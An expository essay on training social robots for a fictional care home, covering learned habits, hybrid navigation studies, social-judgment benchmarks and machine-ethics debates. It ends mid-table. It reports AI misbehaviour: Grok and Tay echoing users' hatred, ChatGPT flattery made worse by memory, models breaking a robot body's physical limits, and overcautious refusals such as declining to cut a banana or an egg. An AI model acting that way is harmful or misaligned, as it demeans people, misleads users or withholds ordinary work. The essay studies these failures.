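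Engineers had programmed Grok to copy its users, and it copied their hatred. xAI said the faulty update was separate from the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours. This is consistent with a fault in Grok's instructions, which the company could correct without retraining the model.

The explanation includes no figures from the ablations, so outsiders can't judge how completely the three lines account for what happened. It also doesn't show how much the language model's training contributed, because it doesn't compare Grok with a differently trained model under the same instructions. Training may well have played a part, since the model could already produce extremist arguments fluently when a discussion prompted it to. Musk's own diagnosis, quoted by PolitiFact, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

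A harmless-seeming instruction could cause similar trouble at Harbour House. Engineers might tell the robot to match each resident's tone, playful with one and formal with another. If a resident then complains bitterly about the "lazy foreign girl" on the night shift, the robot may agree with him in the same words.

Whether such behaviour lasts depends on what the robot stores. A remark kept only in the current conversation stops affecting the robot when the conversation ends. But if the robot saves a note that the night nurse is lazy, it may repeat this to the nurse's manager a month later. OpenAI reported some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

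### Weights that change during use

People often cite Tay as an example of a machine that learned bad behaviour from the public. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and gave it the manner of a young American woman. On the day of its release, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to adapt its speech to particular people. Within hours it was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and the company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

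The remarks that Tay repeated clearly came from its users. Its other remarks may have come from stored conversations, from the public data Microsoft had used to train it, or from weights that changed during those hours. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can quickly change how a chatbot talks, but not that they did so by changing its weights.

Robots whose weights changed during use provide clearer evidence of learning, but that learning was deliberate. Nagahisa and colleagues' robot learned to wait for people to pass, and Wang and colleagues' robots got better at restocking groceries and brewing tea. In both cases the researchers chose what to reward and measured collisions or completed jobs. Success rates might not show whether a tea-brewing robot had also become abrupt with bystanders.

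None of these cases involves a home or delivery robot that acquired a bad habit on site, but this is only weak evidence that such habits are rare. Makers often let a robot on site change its notes and settings but not its weights, which prevents it from acquiring habits through changes to its weights. If a robot does change, its owners may not notice, because few will have recorded how it behaved in its first week. Staff may also come to see a gradual change as normal.

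### How to find out when a habit was acquired

A change in a robot's behaviour after its time at Harbour House may not be something it learned there. Suppose it opened doors without waiting for a reply in 5 of 100 trials at the factory and in 45 of 100 trials three months later. It may have learned this from the staff. But the actors at the factory may have answered every knock at once, while the residents of Harbour House may take ten seconds to reply. In that case, the robot may have been just as unlikely to wait ten seconds when it was at the factory, where it seldom had to.

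To rule this out, the maker has to keep an exact copy of the robot's software as delivered, including its weights, notes, settings and written instructions. After three months, researchers can run the delivered copy and the current copy on the same robot, at the same doors, with actors who answer slowly. If both copies barge in equally often, the robot already had the habit when it was delivered. If only the current copy barges in, something has changed since delivery.

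The researchers can then swap parts between the two copies to find where the habit is stored. The table shows invented results for how often the robot opened the door without waiting in 100 trials. The settings and written instructions are the same throughout.

| | Notes as delivered | Notes after three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights as delivered | 6 | 41 |
| Weights after three months | 9 | 45 |

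The new notes add 35 or 36 cases with either set of weights, while the new weights add only three or four, which could be chance. The habit is therefore mainly in the notes, and the researchers can remove them one at a time until they find the instruction to go straight in to one resident. xAI's test of Grok's instructions worked in a similar way. If the new notes and weights had an effect only together, the weights might have changed how the robot interprets its notes.

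Even this doesn't prove the robot learned the habit from people at Harbour House. In the second month, the maker may have sent out an update trained on recordings from other homes. The maker's update records would help, but comparing several homes would be a stronger test.

Researchers could choose half of the homes at random and ask the staff there to follow a harmless custom that no robot is likely to have seen before, such as tapping the door frame twice before knocking. *NormGym* uses arbitrary rules for the same reason. All the robots would start with the same software and receive the same updates. Researchers would then film each robot in a building new to all the robots, and people who didn't know which home it came from would watch the videos and record whether it tapped the door frame.

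The strength of this test depends on the number of homes. With ten homes, there are 252 ways to choose the five where staff will tap. If the robots from exactly those five homes tap afterwards and the other five don't, the probability of that match occurring by chance is 1 in 252. With six homes, three of them chosen for tapping, it is 1 in 20. With a thousand more visits to one home, we could measure that robot's habit more precisely, but this wouldn't lower that probability because every visit would involve the same robot and staff.

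The researchers should also place a few non-learning robots in homes where the staff tap. If these robots begin to tap too, the cause must be something other than learning on site, such as an update from the maker. A robot that doesn't tap during a final test in another building may have learned to tap only at the doors of its own home, so researchers should repeat the test there before concluding that it learned nothing.

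Researchers can use a harmless custom to show that robots acquire habits from staff, but not to show how readily they acquire bad ones. Testing that directly would mean asking some staff to barge in on residents, which no care home should allow. When the robots arrive, researchers could instead record how often staff already barge in, and later check whether the robots change most in the homes where this is most common. The result would be harder to interpret because homes differ in other ways. For example, an understaffed home may have hurried carers and may also have set its robot to a faster schedule, which could itself change how the robot behaves.

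## Do hybrid robots perform better than programmed or fully learned ones?

Suppose a maker tests three robots at Harbour House, one programmed by hand, one trained end to end and one with a hybrid design, and the hybrid robot delivers tea with the fewest complaints. This result supports the hybrid design only if the comparison was fair. Otherwise, a better camera or a wider corridor could explain it just as well. The maker should run all three policies on the same machine, give them the same deliveries to the same residents, and train the learned parts on the same recordings.

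Engineering effort is harder to equalise. If engineers spent 600 hours writing and tuning the hybrid robot's hand-made parts, the end-to-end team should get 600 hours too, but it would probably spend them recording more demonstrations, and the robots would no longer learn from the same data. Researchers should hold the data equal if they want to know what hand-made structure contributes, though a care home that wants the best robot for its money would learn more from a test with equal effort.

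The amount of data can also change the answer, as these invented success rates show.

| Hours of recordings | Hybrid design | End-to-end learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 100 | 72% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 85% |

The hybrid robot performs better than the fully learned one when both have 10 hours of recordings, and worse when both have 1,000. Sutton's argument implies this pattern, but a single comparison can't test it because it covers only one amount of data.

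### Three ways to pass a person

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*. Their hand-made policy was move_base, a well-known navigation program that plans a short route around obstacles and has no rules about manners. Their learned policy was trained by behaviour cloning on SCAND, 8.7 hours of recordings of four people steering robots around a busy university campus in Texas. The hybrid switched between the two policies.

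The team first replayed the recordings to find out where hand-made planners go wrong. At each moment, move_base planned a route to the place that the human-steered robot reached 10 metres further on, and the team measured the largest gap between the two routes. In more than 80 percent of scenes, the gap was about a metre or less. Three other planners, which do have rules about people, did not match the human routes any better. In about 5 percent of scenes, the hand-made planners strayed more than three metres from the human route. These scenes often required some reasoning about people. For example, a robot getting through a queue must approach carefully and expect people to make room.

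The team used these comparisons to build the switch:

1. They labelled each recorded scene according to whether move_base's route stayed close to the human one.
2. They trained a classifier to predict this label from the robot's last two seconds of sensor readings.
3. They trained the hybrid's learned policy only on the scenes where move_base strayed.
4. On the robot, the classifier chooses move_base if it predicts an acceptable route, and the learned policy otherwise.

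Engineers then added two rules by hand. The robot changes policy only when enough of the classifier's recent predictions agree, so it doesn't switch rapidly between the two. If the robot comes within a set distance of an obstacle, move_base immediately takes over for a set time.

In further replays on campus scenes held back from training, behaviour cloning followed the human routes more closely than move_base did. It did much worse on scenes the team staged in a laboratory, while move_base did as well as it had on the campus scenes. The hybrid roughly matched the better policy on each set. This matters for a robot that moves from Elm House to Harbour House, because its makers can't know in advance how closely the new building resembles the training data.

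The team also tested all three methods on people, using a wheeled robot at one university and a four-legged robot at another. Ten people took part in each situation. Each person had fifteen encounters with the robot, five per method in random order, and answered four or five questions after every encounter. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Robot and situation | Hand-made planner | Hybrid | Behaviour cloning |
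| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 4.04 | 3.63 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 4.06 | 2.49 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Four-legged, head-on | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.41 |
| Four-legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.48 | 3.13 |
| Four-legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.82 | 3.54 |

The hybrid scored highest in four of the six cases, and the hand-made planner narrowly led in the other two. The hybrid was also the most consistent, with a lowest average of 3.48, compared with 2.66 for the hand-made planner and 2.49 for behaviour cloning.

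The wheeled robot's head-on encounters show that switching between two policies can work better over a whole run than using either one alone. The hand-made planner, move_base, passed very close to the person. Behaviour cloning avoided the person but couldn't get back on course, and the researchers had to stop the robot near a wall. The hybrid robot used its learned policy to keep its distance and then move_base to reach the goal. At the intersection and the doorway, the wheeled robot's classifier mostly chose move_base, so the small differences between those two columns are weak evidence of the value of learning.

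Raj and colleagues tested all three methods on the same robots in the same situations, but didn't put equal engineering effort into each. They tuned the hybrid's two extra rules for each robot and location. Behaviour cloning had no rule for close range, and the researchers had to step in to prevent collisions. Some of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from its close-range rule rather than from its classifier. Behaviour cloning is also a basic method, as they acknowledge, and a better learned policy might have matched the hybrid. The statistical tests compared all three methods at once, so a significant result doesn't establish that the hybrid outperformed the better of the other two.

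The study is therefore moderate evidence that built-in structure helps when data are scarce. With under nine hours of recordings, a hand-made planner provided the reliability that the learned policy lacked. Combinations also did better than hand-made rules alone in Han and colleagues' tests on a real robot and in the comfort ratings for RLSLM.

### Social principles taken from human games

Engineers can also build knowledge of how people coordinate into a learned policy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, tested this in a keyboard game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Each can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the car's player ends on −100 and the pedestrian's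 on −150. A game lasts about six seconds.

The team recorded 3,456 games among 96 adults and looked for what distinguished those with high combined scores. They found three principles.

The outcome of a good game becomes predictable early. To measure this, the team trained a network to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first or collision) and calculated their entropy:

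entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, it is 0.57. The entropy fell quickly in the best games, but before collisions it stayed high until late.

In good games, one player also claims priority and the other gives way. The team expressed each player's attitude as an angle, from 0° (caring only about their own progress) to 90° (caring only about the other's). In the best games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, such as 20° and 70°. The total would be 40° if both players pushed ahead at 20° each, or 140° if both held back at 70° each.

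The remaining principle is that both players recognise who has the advantage. The player who starts closer to the crossing or moves faster usually goes first. The car also went first more often when starting positions and speeds were balanced, presumably because its player loses less in a collision.

The team wrote these principles into the instructions of five language models, without changing the models' weights. The models were too slow for live play, so the team trained small policies to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had people play against these policies. The policy based on the three principles earned nearly four times the combined score of one based only on a description of the game, and 43 percent more than pairs of people did. The people who played against it averaged 68 points each, more than with any other policy.

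A plain instruction to be careful could achieve most of the fourfold gain over the baseline. One version simply told the model to put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first, and the principles beat it by only 12 percent. By the same figures, this cautious version also beat pairs of people by about 28 percent. The principles were more clearly useful for avoiding timidity. When the team tested five language models on short replays of human games, cautious instructions made the models much less likely to go first, while the principles kept four of the five at or above the human level.

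Yang and colleagues also trained four small networks to imitate the human games. When all the policies played one another, none of the imitators did as well as the policy with the principles. The imitator trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. In his work on ALVINN, Pomerleau similarly warned that a network trained only on good driving would not learn to recover from mistakes.

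This comparison comes closer to holding the data equal, because the principles and the imitators both came from the same human games. But the policy with the principles also benefited from what DeepSeek's model had learned elsewhere. In a further experiment that partly answers this objection, the team used the principles as rewards in reinforcement learning. The principles still helped, while agents trained only on the game's score performed poorly.

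The study supports combining built-in structure with data, since researchers had to study thousands of games to find the principles they used. It is weaker evidence about real encounters, where people can step aside, speak or wave someone through. In the games, the player controlling the car had less to lose in a collision and tended to go first. A robot that followed this principle at Harbour House would push ahead of frail residents and could harm them, so its makers would need to reverse it.

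### Two humanoids in unfamiliar homes

Two systems from September 2026 operated humanoid robots in homes the robots had not seen before. Figure, a Californian robot company, relied mainly on training, while a team from Stanford and Caltech connected a general-purpose model to a library of ready-made skills.

On 17 September Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced a model called Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026) wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, describes the experiment based on Figure's account. The robot's three chores were putting away 13 to 15 toys, making a bed, and folding towels and placing them in a basket. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person intervening for safety.

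Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to ifanr (爱范儿), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). It had practised the three chores in the test, but in other places and with other objects. Figure trained a separate policy for each chore from one shared model, and checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the test had not appeared in the training data for the chores.

The shared model had learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained a second model without it and kept the architecture, training method, chore recordings and tests the same. The second model succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so the gain seems to come more from broad experience than from practice at these particular chores.

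This is a well-controlled test of data, but the comparison model was weak because it started from random weights, with no pretraining. Developers rarely build household robots that way now, and Figure had started its previous model, Helix 02, from a pretrained model of images and language. The 47-point gain shows that pretraining on human behaviour is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than pretraining on the web.

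Helix 2.5 weakens Goldberg's objection that recordings of people can't make up for the shortage of robot data. Tencent Technology reports that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or 2,100 years of it each year. At that rate, Figure would need about 48 years to reach Goldberg's target of 100,000 years, although his target was for robot data. Figure achieved the 56 percent success rate with far less data than that.

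Figure did not compare Helix 2.5 with a hybrid design, so the result can't show that hand-made parts are unnecessary, but the company has been removing them. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a learned controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered code for stable, natural movement. The robot still isn't ready to work unsupervised. If it succeeded at each of the three chores 56 percent of the time, independently, it would complete all three in about 18 percent of homes. It is also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration described by Zhidongxi (智东西) in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

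*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the vision-language-action model that many humanoids use. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, chooses directly from a library of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, and opening a drawer and taking something out of it. The model receives feedback on how each skill went, so it can try again or change its plan.

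In a new kitchen, the robot first explores, collecting video, depth images and laser scans while Astra chooses where it looks. Astra then builds a three-dimensional simulation of the room from these data, which helps it keep track of things that are out of view. In one job, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it. The robot used its stored images to work out which drawer held the medicine, opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw away a spoiled carton. In another, it gathered bags of coffee and threw out cartons of milk and juice that had gone bad. Huh and colleagues used no training data from the kitchen, but they do not report success rates for either job.

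| | Helix 2.5 | *HomeBody* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Figure 03 | Unitree G1 |
| What selects the next movement | A trained policy for each chore | A general model chooses a skill, and the skill produces the movement |
| Preparation in a new home | None | The robot explores and maps the room |
| Adding a new chore | Recordings of the chore, which can come from other places | An instruction, if existing skills are enough; otherwise a new skill |
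| Result | 237 successes in 420 trials | Two jobs in one kitchen, with no success rate |

Comparing these systems doesn't show which approach is better, because they used different robots and did different jobs, but it does suggest different strengths. *HomeBody* can combine known skills in new ways to carry out a spoken request, but none of its listed skills would let it fold a towel. Figure's robot learned to fold towels from recordings, but its three tests didn't include a vague request about something out of sight.

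Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use a pretrained model to suggest actions and a separate model to check them. *HomeBody* departs from this division, while *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) keeps more of it. In the latter, Astra marks a destination on an overhead map, and a conventional planner finds a path and checks it for collisions. The robot found a bed, walked to an area with fruit and vegetables, and returned to the same bed after researchers switched off some of the lights. Like the two kitchen jobs, this shows that such a hybrid can work in a new place, but not how often.

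### Social judgment in a simulated household

Handling toys and towels tests little of what makes Harbour House difficult. *LUDIUS*, a benchmark that researchers at two companies and Seoul National University released in November 2026, tests social judgment. A general-purpose model controls a simulated household robot through commands such as "say", "knock", "search" and "hand over". It faces 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks of family life. Three weeks follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three focus on requests that involve several people, on safety, and on the customs of a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year.

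Where possible, software scores an episode by checking what the robot did. In one episode, a small child asks for a blue cup that she thinks holds juice, but an adult has told the robot that it contains wine. To pass, the robot has to move the cup, because refusing alone would leave it within her reach. For conversations, a language model does the scoring. Its scores matched the majority view of three human judges on about 90 percent of the points they checked.

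The residents are also simulated, by another language model that usually selects their reactions from a script and sometimes writes a new one. Real residents may react differently. The benchmark also identifies the speaker for the robot, handles its detailed movements, and begins each episode with a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly. A robot at Harbour House would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. The results therefore concern the choice of what to say and do, and are probably optimistic.

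Every model did worst on requests involving several people. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 percent of those episodes, compared with 83.5 percent overall. The models seem to struggle to keep track of what each person knows. In the three household weeks, the leading models from six developers passed an average of 87.4 percent of episodes that required them to remember someone's preferences or history, but only 66.1 percent of those that required reasoning about what someone believed. For example, a resident asks for an apple from the kitchen, unaware that a housemate has had it thrown away. The robot may remember that the apple is gone and still go to fetch it. Such situations are common in care homes, because residents, relatives and staff know different things.

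The models followed stated customs much more reliably. To check that they weren't just recalling familiar manners, the team reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by having the family serve children before elders. Across seven models, 57 of the 77 combinations of model and episode passed under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 also passed under the reversed rules. This is encouraging for a home whose staff can explain its customs, but *NormGym* suggests that a robot would have much more trouble working them out for itself.

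### What the parts around a model contribute

*LUDIUS* also directly measures how much engineered structure helps. The team kept one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged and added parts around it in three steps. They ran each version on the three household weeks, 450 episodes in total.

| Version | Older couple | Engaged couple | Roommates | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal interface | 41.6% | 46.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
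| Tools added | 61.7% | 60.4% | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| Memory added | 83.9% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| Context added | 81.3% | 82.0% | 75.3% | 79.5% |

In the tools step, engineers grouped similar commands, described each one clearly, checked commands before sending them and handled those that failed. This step produced the largest gain, but much of that gain had little to do with social judgment. Without these changes, the model often wrote the robot's reply as ordinary text instead of using the "say" command, so the residents heard nothing.

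The memory step stored lasting facts from earlier days, such as preferences and house rules, and retrieved those relevant to the current request. Before this step was added, the model read the full text of every earlier scene, so it already had the information. The gain of about 10 points therefore came from better organisation. The step is itself a hybrid, because a language model extracted the facts.

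The context step gave the model general instructions about its role and labelled the visible faces. It added only 2.1 points on average, all from the engaged couple, while the older couple's score fell slightly. With 450 episodes, a difference this small could be chance. The gain from each step may also depend on the order in which the steps were added, since a good memory helps little if the robot doesn't speak.

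The choice of model made a large difference in the same household weeks. With all the engineered parts in place, OpenAI's older GPT-4o averaged 24.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 85.8 percent. Even with only the minimal interface, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o did with every part. But adding those parts raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 33 points, about five times the gain from replacing it with GPT-6 Astra.

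Training on relevant data also helped. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, improved its overall score from 26.8 to 52.9 percent after training on social situations, including some from the software that generated the benchmark's scenarios. Most of the improvement came from carrying out its decisions more reliably, as GPT-5.6 Sol had done with better tools, so training and engineering partly fixed the same fault. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 60.5 percent without the special training.

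If later models use the "say" command correctly without help, some of the gain from engineered tools will disappear, as Sutton would expect. The gain from memory may last longer, because a robot will always need to find the facts about its own household. But a better model might pick them out of the full record unaided. Running GPT-6 Astra with the minimal interface would be a simple first test. If it scored close to 85.8 percent, the engineered parts would have been mostly a temporary aid. If it stayed near 46 percent, a stronger model would still need them.

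## What should give way when local custom conflicts with a built-in rule?

A robot that learns local customs well will eventually learn one that conflicts with a rule its engineers built in. Suppose the robot faces three such conflicts in its first month at Harbour House.

The robot's engineers programmed it to announce itself aloud whenever it enters a room, so that it doesn't startle anyone. But on Sunday evenings the residents sit in silence for half an hour to remember friends who have died, and an announcement would disturb the silence.

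The robot also has a rule to address people respectfully. Mr Novak has spilled his food since his stroke, and most of the residents and staff call him "Dribbles".

Then Mrs Hale asks the robot to put her neighbour's walking frame out of his reach at bedtime, because he wanders into her room at night. Without the frame he may fall, and the robot has a rule against actions likely to injure someone.

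The robot should follow the custom of keeping quiet on Sunday, but it should not use the nickname, despite the custom, or move the frame when asked. Most people would want this, but it is hard to design a robot that gets all three cases right when its engineers have never heard of Sunday silences or Mr Novak.

### Rules, learning and hybrids

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides strategies for building machines that act as if they were moral into top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and hybrids of the two. In a top-down approach, engineers write moral principles into the software, which works out what those principles require in each situation. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, feedback or experience.

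A year later, in *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued that top-down rules are weak because the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and some are impossible to compute because any action has endless consequences. A rule against causing harm forbids the robot to take the walking frame, but it might also forbid leaving Mrs Hale to be frightened every night. A narrower rule against ever moving a mobility aid settles her request, but the robot would then also leave a frame blocking a fire exit. Allen and colleagues expected a machine with such rules to behave inoffensively only in situations its designers had predicted, and nobody had predicted the Sunday silence.

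They thought that training a machine somewhat as children grow up might be the most feasible approach, but they doubted its reliability because the same process often fails with people. A robot that learned only from Harbour House would get the silence right, but it would learn the nickname faster because it hears the nickname at every meal and the silence comes once a week.

Fisher, List and colleagues point out in *Engineering Moral Machines* that engineers can, at least in principle, prove that explicit moral rules work as intended. Training a machine to tell right from wrong is slow and error-prone, and it needs examples that even philosophers disagree about. A trained machine may also be unable to explain its choices, which would make it hard for a care home manager to answer a complaint.

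Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, describes a hybrid as a framework of values that is set in advance and adapted to the local setting through learning. She gives examples from elder care, such as how often a machine should remind someone to drink, or how long it should wait before alerting relatives that a person hasn't moved. No single number suits every resident, but engineers can say in advance that health, privacy and autonomy are at stake. She considers hybrids promising but at an early stage. Her description leaves open how much belongs in the framework and whether anything the robot learns may change it.

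### Olson's case for fixed moral principles

Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks learning should never change the most basic principles. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022), Olson argued that a machine that learns norms only from data is moral only by luck. It will learn true moral beliefs if the people around it behave well, but it would learn the opposite just as easily from people who behave badly.

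His example is Tay, the chatbot that began repeating Twitter users' abuse within hours of its release. Tay is an imperfect example because it both attacked and praised feminism and seems to have had no settled beliefs to corrupt, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A robot that adopts whatever the local practice is would call the same man "Mr Novak" in a kind home and "Dribbles" in an unkind one, depending only on where its maker had sent it.

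Olson's remedy is to give the machine a few moral first principles, such as one against harming others, and have it check learned norms against them. It can then distinguish what people here think one should do from what one should actually do. If a nurse at Harbour House says "Take Dribbles his tea", for example, the robot has to identify who she means. It can learn the nickname as a fact about how people talk, deliver the tea and still call him Mr Novak.

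According to Olson, conventions have no first principle behind them, so a machine can learn them only from people. The robot will therefore stay silent, as local custom requires, if its engineers have stored "announce yourself" as a convention. If they have stored it as a first principle, because it prevents people from being startled, the robot will say hello.

Olson also proposed a test based on psychologists' questions about whether an act would be all right if someone in authority allowed it or if it happened somewhere else. Researchers would train a model on situations with ordinary moral judgments, then on the same situations with the judgments reversed. They would also add false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. The model should change its judgments about conventions but not about moral matters. The test has to check both, because a model that had stopped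 learning would also keep its moral judgments. Olson reported no results from the test.

Somebody must first decide which cases are moral and which are conventional, and this is difficult. Olson's example of a conventional offence is a boy entering a girls' bathroom. Many people would call that a moral matter because it involves privacy, and a care home would certainly say the same of a robot walking in on a resident in the bath.

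### Railton's case for learning

The philosopher Peter Railton doubts that engineers could write the principles in a usable form. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he observed that people still disagree about the fundamental principles of ethics. Even an agreed principle doesn't settle what counts as harm in a particular case, or when circumstances release someone from a promise. He cited the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a person's duties can conflict and that no strict rule determines which matters more. People have to judge, which they learn to do through long experience. A robot with a rule against demeaning people would still have to notice that Mr Novak's smile is strained and that another resident loves being called "Duchess".

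Railton takes the way children learn as his model. In many societies, children get fairly little explicit moral teaching, but they become sensitive to harm and unfairness as they learn how the world works and what other people want and believe. He suggests that children may need only a modest set of priors, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust people until experience gives them reason not to. Machines might start with similar priors and learn from working with people.

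Such a learner wouldn't necessarily copy everyone around it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton described how children of three or four respond when a substitute teacher introduces new rules. They will accept a rule that they must raise a hand before speaking, but if the teacher tells them to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse and explain that it would hurt. These children make the distinction that Olson's test is meant to detect. Olson would have engineers supply the principles behind it, while Railton thinks a good learner can find the distinction.

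Railton also rejects giving machines our values, because "there is no unique value system that we possess". He would not use an average of public opinion either, which has changed greatly over the past few centuries, partly for the better. He asked his own students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its one occupant, to spare five people on a crossing. Within a few years, the share who approved of programming cars this way rose from 35 to 65 percent. These were informal classroom polls, but they show how quickly a majority view built into a machine could become outdated. He would prefer machines that work acceptably under a range of well-supported moral theories. He argues that nearly all such theories give everyone's interests equal weight, require similar treatment in similar cases and forbid using people merely as a means. Those shared features already count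 against a joke at Mr Novak's expense.

Olson and Railton disagree most clearly about whether later experience may override a machine's basic moral commitments. Olson says it may not, so he rejects training a model on carefully chosen moral examples and then letting it keep learning in the world. Railton wants machines to hold their goals with some uncertainty, so that they can criticise themselves and sometimes correct us. But he also speaks of building a "moral core" that would remain as machines become more intelligent, and Olson would have machines learn which actions cause harm. Their designs might therefore have a good deal in common.

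After three years of hearing "Dribbles" from nearly everyone, a robot with Olson's principles would reject the name as firmly as on its first day, if the principles work. Railton's robot may reject it too, but only if its earlier learning was good enough to withstand the others' example. Railton acknowledges that as children's social understanding grows, they also come to favour people they see as members of their own group. His evidence comes from human children, and he says he has no expertise in training machines this way. Olson's approach is safer where a single mistake could break someone's hip. Railton's better explains how a robot could tell that one nickname hurts and another pleases.

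### Written rules for robots

Google DeepMind has tested rules that a robot's model interprets using what it learned in training. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call these rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The constitution is ordinary text added to the model's instructions, and the model checks proposed actions against it.

The team wrote some constitutions by hand and generated others. To generate rules, software added a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, to real images of homes and offices. A language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and rules that would exclude the bad ones. The software merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists. To amend a rule, a language model invented a case in which the rule gave a bad result, then rewrote the rule to cover that case. For example, a robot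 that may never injure a human could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

The team's benchmark, ASIMOV, draws partly on hospital reports of injuries. It measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The team repeated the test after telling the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. They did this to see how much of the model's judgment came from the constitution's written rules.

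| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement after the reversal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two general rules about being a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

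Almost all of the improvement from 58.6 percent to the best average, 84.3, comes from the reversal. Under ordinary instructions, the longest constitution added only about four points, and two short rules did slightly better. The model had evidently acquired most of its judgment in general training, which fits Railton's view. The reversal favours Olson, since detailed rules preserved most of that judgment when the model's own sense of good and bad became unreliable. But the comparison exaggerates the rules' benefit, because with no constitution to apply, the team asked the model directly whether an instruction was undesirable, which is the answer it had been told to reverse.

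Amending rules sometimes made them worse. Ten rounds of amendment reduced the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent. The constitution with the highest average is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so few care-home managers would have time to check it.

In live tests, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile, and rejected cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana decision to a lack of common sense, but they regard the egg as a moral question on which people differ. One of their generated constitutions tells the robot to "communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". That rule would be a poor guide on a Sunday evening at Harbour House. They intend these constitutions for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

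A second version of the benchmark followed later that year in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether models recognise physical risks and obey the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after delivery, every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such limits at least 30 percent of the time. Those models are now more than a year old.

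In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models for controlling robots, along with a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The company reports significant gains in following safety instructions. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

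Caution can also interfere with a robot's work. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which reasoning about safety often made models complete fewer tasks. It also describes ENPIRE, a system that improves itself within fixed safety limits and counts every breach of them as a failure. These limits resemble Olson's guard rails, applied to physical safety. Most of these tests concern injury, so they are better evidence about the walking frame case than about the nickname case.

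### Four ways to settle a conflict

Engineers could rank the robot's rules in a fixed order, give each norm a weight, have the robot ask someone, or restrict who may teach it what. The table applies each method to the three conflicts.

| Method | Sunday silence | "Dribbles" | Walking frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed priority | Fails if "announce yourself" outranks custom | Works if respect outranks custom and the robot recognises the insult | Works if preventing falls outranks requests |
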